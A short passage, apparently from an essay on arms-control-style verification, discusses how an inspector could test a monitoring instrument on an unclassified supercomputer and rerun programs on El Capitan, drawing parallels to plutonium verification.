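The testing procedure transfers better. A monitor could try her instrument in open mode on Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified sister machine, using public simulations and training programs of her own, and see all the raw readings. She could then choose some of these programs to rerun on El Capitan in secure mode, as the Russians did with their plutonium sample. This would make a rigged instrument harder to hide, but it wouldn't show how the instrument responds to the secret codes, which may behave quite differently from the public ones. Langner and colleagues also had to calibrate their system on unclassified samples unlike the real items. They could simulate what they weren't allowed to measure because plutonium follows the same known physics in any shape. The monitor can't simulate the power use or traffic of a program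 she has never seen.
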